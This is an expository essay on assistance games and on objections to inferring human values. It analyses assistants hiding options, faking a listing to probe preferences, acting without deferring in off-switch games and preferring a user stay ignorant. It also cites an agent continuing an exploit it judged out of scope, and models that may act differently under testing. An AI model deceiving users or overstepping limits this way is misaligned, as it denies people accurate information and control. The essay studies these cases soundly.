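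An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers in a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose for her. If both computers are built for CPUs, her choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant can learn the major one by making one computer look as if it were built for GPUs, provided she picks whichever she likes better. The researchers accept that asking her would be reasonable for a single decision, but think it would be cumbersome for many. They call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. However,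 a real user who saw a GPU computer on the list would believe it was there.

The last reason is noisy choice. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with beta at 1, she picks it 98 percent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. If she reads the manual instead, she almost always picks the better setting when it is worth 7, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1, and her average is 3.86. The assistant should therefore show her the summary.

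This assumes that the noise is error. If the noise instead represents private reasons, as in the economists' version of the formula, her average including those reasons is 4.16 with the manual and 4.02 with the summary, so hiding the manual would make her worse off.

### Whole policies instead of single actions

These results are consistent with the standard theorem that information never has negative value, although they seem to contradict it. The theorem applies to a single rational decision maker, who can ignore whatever she doesn't need. Emmons and colleagues extend it to two players by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. A shortened list of CUDA versions by itself gives the person less information than the full list. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer which versions are compatible from the short list but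 not from the full one.

They prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. The proof starts with any optimal pair and replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one. The person can then scramble the extra information herself and behave exactly as before, so the new pair is also optimal.

A person who plays optimally makes no errors, so the manual cannot hurt her. When both computers are built for CPUs, she could also reveal her preference about GPUs by picking the first if she prefers them and the second if she doesn't. She and the assistant would have to agree on this code beforehand, but letting her state her preferences also removes the reason to fake the listing. With the CUDA list, hiding entries is the best policy even when she plays optimally, but it becomes unnecessary if the assistant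 can tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

To measure the trade-off, they simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can only hide products, and it hides those with the lowest second numbers, counting unknown ones as 0.5. The person then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the rest, based on the first numbers. When the assistant knows two of the second numbers, the average value of the chosen product at the two extremes of beta follows directly from this set-up.

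| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding four products means choosing for her, which is best when she would otherwise choose at random. When she chooses well, hiding one product helps slightly, but hiding more keeps her from using too much of what she knows. The researchers ran 30,000 trials in each setting, with beta from 0.01 to 100, and found the same pattern. They also varied how many second numbers the assistant knew, from none to all five. An assistant that knew none lowered the average with each product it hid, and the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding. No real people took part, so we don't know how users would react to products disappearing.

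### An off switch when both sides have private information

In the original off-switch game, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting alone, but that person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The assistant can again act, switch itself off or wait for the person's decision. In the main example, the action is running code to delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

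| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person must decide using only her version number. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth -1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average value across all cases is (-1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best pair of policies raises this to (3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant runs legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and waits only when the code is modern. Although the person is perfectly rational, she is better off when the assistant bypasses her on legacy code.

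Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person's signals contain all the relevant information in the assistant's signals, and never needs to defer if the reverse is true. But the assistant doesn't always defer more as the person learns more. A variant of the example has three versions of the system and two types of code.

| Person's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
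| 1.0 | 1 | -5 |
| 1.1 | -2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the assistant defers less when the person is better informed. If she sees only the first digit of the version number, she allows code only on version 2.0. The assistant always asks first, because running code A unasked would add a gain of 1 on version 1.0 but a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Together they earn 1 on average. If she sees the full number, she also allows code on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. The loss of 2 now happens whether or not the assistant asks, so it does better to run code A unasked and gain 1 on version 1.0. This raises their average to 1.33.

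Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs fixes them without asking only when there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it doesn't ask in either case, and the average falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

Full communication solves the problem with the files. Either the assistant reports the type of code and the person can make every decision, or she reports her version and the assistant can. Both arrangements earn 2, so a developer who wants to keep the person in charge loses nothing by having the assistant report.

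A limited channel is less dependable. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that could be in any of three situations. Without messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it can tell the person which of two dangerous situations it is in and act alone in the third, which may be by far the most common. With three messages, it can go back to always waiting. Under their payoffs, always waiting is equally good when there are two messages, but slightly smaller losses in the common situation would break the tie.

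*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that the value of asking a person for approval can depend on whether she treats the question as evidence. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a failing bracket. The hazard makes the grab worth -840 to the operator, but she can't see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent and values a safe grab at 430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking her reduces the payoff by 100. If she doesn't treat the question as evidence, she would approve anyway, so the robot gains nothing by asking and goes ahead. But if both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer the hazard from the question and stop the robot. If an assistant asked Ana to approve every step, she couldn't infer a hazard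 from being asked.

### Building houses in Minecraft

All of these games are small enough to solve by hand. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a much larger one, in which it helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Placing or removing a block earns 1 if it brings the house closer to the plan and -1 if it takes it further away. Both players can see all the blocks, so only the person has private information.

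They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so the clearest lesson was to leave them alone. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the game will go.
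2. A tree search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program on which the method builds, could do this with the known rules of the game, but here the next state depends on the person and the reward on the hidden plan.
3. The assistant plays many games with a simulated person. The network then learns from the actual plans, the person's actions and the results of the search, and the process repeats.

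The choice of simulated person matters a great deal. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included an experienced player as assistant. After five minutes, real people had finished 42 percent of a house. A simulated builder that only maximised reward had finished 97 percent, one that only imitated the recordings had finished 17 percent, and one that combined imitation with search had finished 44 percent. The table shows results with the imitation-only builder and with the combined one.

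| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitator | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitator | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Combined | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Combined | Trained to predict the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Combined | Then fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
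| Combined | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of building actions they needed. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

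The fine-tuned assistant was a weak baseline because it learned from only nine sessions with an expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply when a second player is acting and most moves are steps in some direction. AssistanceZero's training also relied on knowing the plan of every practice house. The researchers suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a written task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. A chatbot that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. For code, hidden tests could serve as the judge. Ana's travel preferences don't come with a plan or tests, so someone would have to write these, and the assistant would learn to serve travellers like the ones described.

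### Correcting a robot in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a class of games that needs no such search. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape has both new blocks at the side, and the other has one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives this only a 20 percent chance. She puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted this shape would always do that, and someone who wanted the other would do it half the time. Its probability for her shape rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, that would also have spoiled the shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for her shape is below one third,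 she can't get it.

Their method makes the robot also consider what the person would have done if she had wanted a different shape. If she wanted a block on top, she would do better to put it there herself, because even a simple robot would then know which shape she wanted. If she puts a block at the side instead, both blocks must belong there. A robot that assumes the person is fully rational becomes certain of this, whatever it believed before. She loses nothing by signalling this way, since the order of the blocks doesn't affect the finished shape. When every goal has its own signal of this kind, a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, and computing it takes about as long as solving the game with the goal known.

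The robot can do worse than an ordinary one with people who don't think about how it will interpret them. Half of the 80 percent who want a block on top would start at the side, and the robot would misunderstand them, so it would fail in 40 percent of all games. The ordinary robot fails only the 20 percent who want both blocks at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot at least gives people more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of them is. That argument is good for someone who uses the robot every day and can learn its conventions, but weaker for a first-time user.

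### The cost of computing the best policies

Finding the best pair of policies in a partially observable assistance game is NEXP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Even the one-step off-switch version is NP-complete. Emmons and colleagues point out that sharing all private information would turn the game into a POMDP, which is probably easier to solve. They also note that deciding what to hide can be easy even when the overall problem is hard. For example, it may be difficult to work out which CUDA versions are compatible, but it is simple to hide the incompatible ones.

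In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which only the person sees her current preference. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are already 10^20 pairs of policies. Their approximation algorithms run in polynomial time and, in the long run, earn at least 1 - 1/e (about 63 percent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would make many apparently hard problems easy. The guarantee assumes that the person follows an algorithm too, and that the assistant, unlike the machine in the original assistance game, sees the reward after every round. They leave open the case in which the assistant also has private information.

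### Giving a machine reasons to withhold information

Some of these models give an assistant a reason to keep a person ignorant. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant asks a person whether to allow an action, and she infers nothing from being asked. There are three equally likely situations. The action is worth 1 in the first, either 2 or -3 in the second, depending on something only the assistant sees, and -4 in the third. If she can tell all three apart, she allows the action only in the first, and its average value is 0.33. If she can recognise only the third, she allows it in the other two. The assistant then switches itself off whenever the second situation would bring the loss, and the average rises to 0.5. The assistant would prefer her not to know which of the first two situations she is in. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that an AI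 trusted by both an attacker and a defender can sometimes help the defender most by revealing only part of what it knows.

These results assume that the assistant already has the right goal, or at least the right probabilities for it. Suppose Ana's assistant wrongly believes that she never takes night flights and removes them from her results. She can't tell the list from one made by an assistant that understands her perfectly. She never sees the flight she would have chosen, so nothing prompts her to correct the mistake.

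Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant is interfering and letting them override it. A travel assistant could add one line to say that it has hidden twelve flights, with a button to show them. Ana would keep most of the benefit of a short list and could still find a night flight if she wanted one. Faking an entry to test her preferences is harder to make acceptable, because telling her which entry was fake would ruin the test.

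## Objections that the target cannot be observed

Every method so far assumes that Ana has values for an assistant to discover and that better evidence brings the assistant closer to knowing them. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt one or both assumptions. Others think that even if she has such values, we would never know whether the assistant was serving them.

### From what people do to what a system should do

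David Hume argued that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this to every method that learns from behaviour. When a rater picks one answer over another, the record is the same whether she acted on a deep moral conviction or a passing whim, misread the question, or was trying to influence the next model. More records can sometimes separate these explanations, since a whim will not last, but they cannot establish which motives a machine ought to serve.

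An assistance game supplies the missing premise by assuming that Ana has a reward function for the assistant to maximise. Spizzirri replies that this moves the gap to the assumption, which is itself a moral commitment and, in his view, a false one. He follows Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no function that gives every outcome a number can represent these values completely. A system could keep several scores without adding them up, but to act, it must still pick one option, using a weighting, an arbitrary rule or a human decision.

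Spizzirri is right that the premise has to come from outside the data. Medicine also depends on such a premise, since no blood test shows that patients ought to live, but blood tests still help doctors treat them. Other sciences also use assumptions to estimate things that nobody can see. Astronomers, for example, infer a star's mass from its companion's orbit by assuming a law of gravity, which they can test on other orbits. But no observation can test the premise that an assistant should serve what Ana would endorse on reflection rather than what she clicks, so people have to defend it with reasons. Hume's point therefore makes preference inference depend on a moral assumption, but does not make it impossible. Berlin's view, if true, rules out a complete ranking of outcomes but still allows partial rankings. Ana may have no common measure for her career and her mother's health, and still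 prefer the cheaper of two flights that serve both equally well.

Spizzirri also argues that AI systems change what the words for values mean. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. After a year of friendly conversation, Ana approves things she would once have refused because she trusts the assistant, and its training encouraged that trust because trusting users are easier to help. Her approval is no longer a reliable sign that she chose freely. Spizzirri thinks retraining can never catch up with such changes. That seems too pessimistic, since developers who notice the split, as he did, can start to measure both approval and free choice.

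He says his result limits what these methods can achieve but does not prove them useless. He would prefer systems that develop values through interaction, as children do, but concedes that verifying such values would be at least as difficult. Hume's point would apply there too, because the fact that a process produced a value does not show that the value is good.

### Whether there is a fact to find

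Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows that people may have definite values which behaviour alone cannot reveal. A more radical view is that a person's values do not exist independently of some interpretation of that person. Armstrong has since moved towards this view, treating the assumptions people share when interpreting one another as part of what defines human values, and not only as evidence about them.

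Research on how people form preferences gives this objection some support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences as something people construct from reasons and values. If someone asks Ana what an hour of sleep is worth, she may make up a figure on the spot, and a different question might have led to a different figure. The students in the coffee mug experiment may have had no true price in mind either.

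Armstrong hopes to find the mental models in which people judge one outcome better than another, and to combine these judgements in a way that respects people's own views about which should take priority. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only behaviour. But people also have mental models of one another. When Ana imagines how annoyed her boss will be if she lands late, her brain contains the judgement that landing late is bad, and someone has to decide whether that judgement is her own or part of her model of her boss. Studying how people interpret one another has the same problem, because their habits of interpretation are no easier to identify than their preferences.

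Even if there is no single right interpretation, some are much worse than others. No sensible interpretation puts the mug's value to the students at minus $50 or $5,000. An interpretation in which Ana hates everything she chooses would fit her behaviour, but accepting it would mean dismissing her complaints, her diary and whatever her friends say about her. If the radical view is correct, some questions, such as exactly how much the students value the mug, have no unique answer, while others have the same answer under every interpretation that people would accept. The assistant again faces partial identification, but in this case even looking inside Ana's head would not narrow the range of answers.

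### Intentions that people reconstruct afterwards

Suppose the assistant books Ana a hotel, a fire alarm keeps her awake, and she says this is not what she wanted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that people easily reconstruct them once they know the outcome. They can then call almost any bad result unintended and explain every failure as "misaligned", an explanation no test could refute. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned with the intentions of the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, people judging it by its consequences would have to call it misaligned, and nobody could say how long to wait before judging.

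Großmann's own remedy is to fix the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known when they acted. Ana could write down before the trip that she wants a refundable fare and a hotel with good reviews. The assistant would then have failed if it booked a non-refundable fare, even if she never needed to cancel, but not if the alarm went off in a well-reviewed hotel.

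Much of the evidence about current systems already meets this standard. Checking whether a coding agent opened the files it claims to have reviewed does not require anyone to remember what they intended. Großmann also cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The limits were clear enough at the time that one agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", though it added that its peers were doing it and concluded that they should continue.

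A target fixed in advance can still be incomplete. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a similar interaction, the same help becomes dangerous, but a list of dangerous tasks written before the discovery would not have included it. This makes good tests hard to write, but it does not make misalignment untestable. The criticism is fair, however, when someone uses the word "misalignment" without saying what the target was.

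### What finite tests can certify

Knowing what Ana wants is different from knowing whether a system will keep doing it. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that researchers can never know whether it will. He compares the rule of telling people the truth with the rule of telling them the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lying. All evidence from before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date. He concludes that only the methods we use on one another, such as policing and social pressure, can keep AI systems in line.

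Arvan's reasoning would also imply that gravity might stop next year. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a forum discussion of his argument, opens with this comparison and answers that we can trust the simplest explanation in nature but not in a language model, whose training may have complicated side effects. This concern has some merit, particularly if a model can tell when it is being tested. But it is a concern about particular systems, and researchers can look for evidence of the problem. It does not follow from the number of bad rules, because infinitely many rules can have a tiny total probability. Arvan's argument also counts against his own remedy, since any evidence that deterrence works on AI systems would come from a limited number of cases too.

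*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the worry precise with a toy system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and behaves acceptably if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if it behaves acceptably on at least 95 percent of inputs, which means a threshold of 0.05 or less. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those numbers. Both pass all nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so a verifier that must never certify an unaligned system has to reject the aligned one as well.

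Agarwal argues that no verifier can, in general, reject every misaligned system, accept every aligned one and always finish in a reasonable time, although it can do any two of these. For ordinary neural networks, checking even simple properties is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, so no method always gives the right answer, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that current language models have limited context and precision, so only the NP-hardness result strictly applies to them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concludes that a certificate for a bounded set of cases does not extend beyond those cases.

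The toy example also shows that knowing a little about the system can greatly reduce the testing needed. Someone who knows that the system has a single threshold needs only one test, at 0.05, to classify every system except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Someone who can read the threshold in the code needs no tests. The argument from finite testing therefore applies only to verifiers that try inputs without inspecting the system. Agarwal's own experiment used a verifier that does inspect the system. It calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region, which covers infinitely many inputs at once. On a very small network, it certified 49 percent of the region in question but could not certify 64 percent. The network was right on only 95 percent of a grid of points, so it may actually have broken the rule in places.

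Engineers can also choose what to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but propose assembling systems from parts with proven properties. They also propose a filter, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. A commenter in the forum discussion gives the example of Intel, which turned to mathematical proofs of its designs after a flaw in the Pentium chip's division circuit cost it $475 million in 1994, because nobody could test every possible division in a lifetime.

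Intel's engineers knew what to prove because division has an exact definition. The filter, however, needs a judge program that can recognise a good booking, and writing one requires knowing what Ana values. Even if Ana could state her reward function exactly, the limits on certification would remain, because knowing her values does not prove that a given network acts on them.

A guarantee for every system in every situation is impossible, but even without a proof, tests can support claims about one system under stated conditions, though such support is hard to get. If an assistant makes no serious mistake in 3,000 bookings drawn at random from those it will handle, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1 in 1,000. With a million bookings a day, that could still mean hundreds of serious mistakes daily, and the calculation assumes that the assistant behaves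 the same way when nobody is testing it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, finds that with many possible tasks and finite samples, rare, high-stakes situations will always get too little coverage, and recommends concentrating oversight on those that matter most for safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly treats a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and treats the 0.1 percent of cases a system fails as more informative than its 99.9 percent score.

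### Options that nobody has imagined

A very capable system might do things for which people have no concepts. Nobody can give a direct example, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants. If the humans do only jobs that the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, they never study disease, and an epidemic destroys the colonies. If they maximise the satisfaction that comes from killing anteaters, they start farming anteaters. If they are allowed to study disease but can take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal. In the last story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, although an ant that could understand the question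 would no longer be much like an ant.

A person who cannot conceive of two options has no preference between them to observe. Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may therefore be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. For example, if there are objective moral facts, the AI might discover them itself, but it would then be following its own conclusions about what is good for people, which is not what most researchers mean by alignment.

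Some of the ants' problems are different. The ants cannot understand an antifungal, but they could presumably care whether their colony survives, just as Ana can care about landing safely without knowing how a jet engine works. Judging options by results the ants understand would be enough to allow the antifungal. It would not help with the spaceship, because the ants cannot understand its result either. A badly chosen result, such as the number of anteaters killed, would also still lead to farms.

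People can also learn more than ants can. Conitzer doubts that they can learn everything, and mentions that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But he does not think the task is hopeless. Computer scientists often find good solutions to problems they cannot solve efficiently in every case, and he thinks a long period of reflection, or help from less powerful AI, might make something similar possible here. He also accepts that current alignment methods may suit more modest systems. The objection hardly affects an assistant that books flights. People probably could not give complete guidance to a machine as far above us as we are above ants, but they could still forbid the outcomes they understand.

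### Norms in place of preferences

Preferences may be the wrong target. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never defined values and used preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences leave out people's reasons. Ana may take dawn flights because she is ambitious, afraid of her boss or eager to be home for dinner, and a good assistant would treat these cases differently.

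Some economists correct the preferences, but this does not fully answer the objection. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that any correction needs a standard that the preferences do not supply.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms that suit its social role, negotiated by its stakeholders. A travel assistant would follow the norms for a good travel agent, such as telling the customer that a fare is non-refundable. Such norms are easier to observe than preferences because people write them into contracts and professional codes, and complain when someone breaks them. An auditor could check whether the assistant mentioned the fare conditions without knowing anything about Ana's tastes.

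Unwritten norms are harder to infer. If most travel agents quietly steer customers towards hotels that pay them a commission, an observer cannot tell from their behaviour whether this is the norm or a common breach of it. Following other norms requires knowing the customer's preferences. An agent who ought to act in Ana's interest has to find out whether she would rather sleep late or save money. Edelman and colleagues want richer models of value that include people's reasons, but acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. The criticism shows convincingly that preferences are not enough, but a system may still need them, and inferring norms also requires assumptions.

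Someone also has to choose the norms. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces, so nobody has to discover the true ones. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested one such process in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who chose principles for an AI system without knowing what position they would occupy prioritized the worst-off more often than those who knew their position, and endorsed such principles more often on reflection.

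Großmann objects that this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem is easier to investigate, because people can check who took part in a process and whether anyone listened to them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* puts more weight on what happens after a decision. People usually accept controversial decisions by public health officials because democratic institutions oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasons that others may challenge. Developers could hold AI systems to the same standard. This standard would settle what an assistant may do to Ana or other travellers, but not which flight Ana would enjoy.

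### Acting without a single answer

An assistant can sometimes choose well without knowing which account of Ana's preferences is right. Suppose all her past flights were cheap and left late in the morning, so a wish to sleep and a wish to save money explain her bookings equally well. She now wants a weekend in Porto. The table shows what each flight would be worth to her under each account, with staying at home worth 0.

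| Flight | If she cares about sleep | If she cares about money |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m., 60 euros | -4 | 5 |
| 11 a.m., 260 euros | 6 | -3 |
| 7 p.m., 120 euros | 3 | 2 |

Only the evening flight is better than staying at home under both accounts, so the assistant can book it without deciding between them. The drawback of this cautious choice is that, under either account, another flight would have been better by 3. An assistant that maximised the average value would take the 11 a.m. flight once it was more than 62.5 percent sure that Ana cares about sleep. But averaging requires a unit of value to mean the same under both accounts, while the cautious rule requires only a line between acceptable and unacceptable within each.

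If no flight is acceptable under every account, the assistant has to ask Ana. Here a question about sleep would be worth asking anyway. The cautious rule depends on which accounts are on the list. If the list includes one in which Ana wants the opposite of what she seems to want, no flight can pass, because any flight that beats staying at home under one account is worse than staying at home under its opposite. If the list leaves out the fact that she puts her daughter to bed at seven, the evening flight could pass even if it is the worst of the three.
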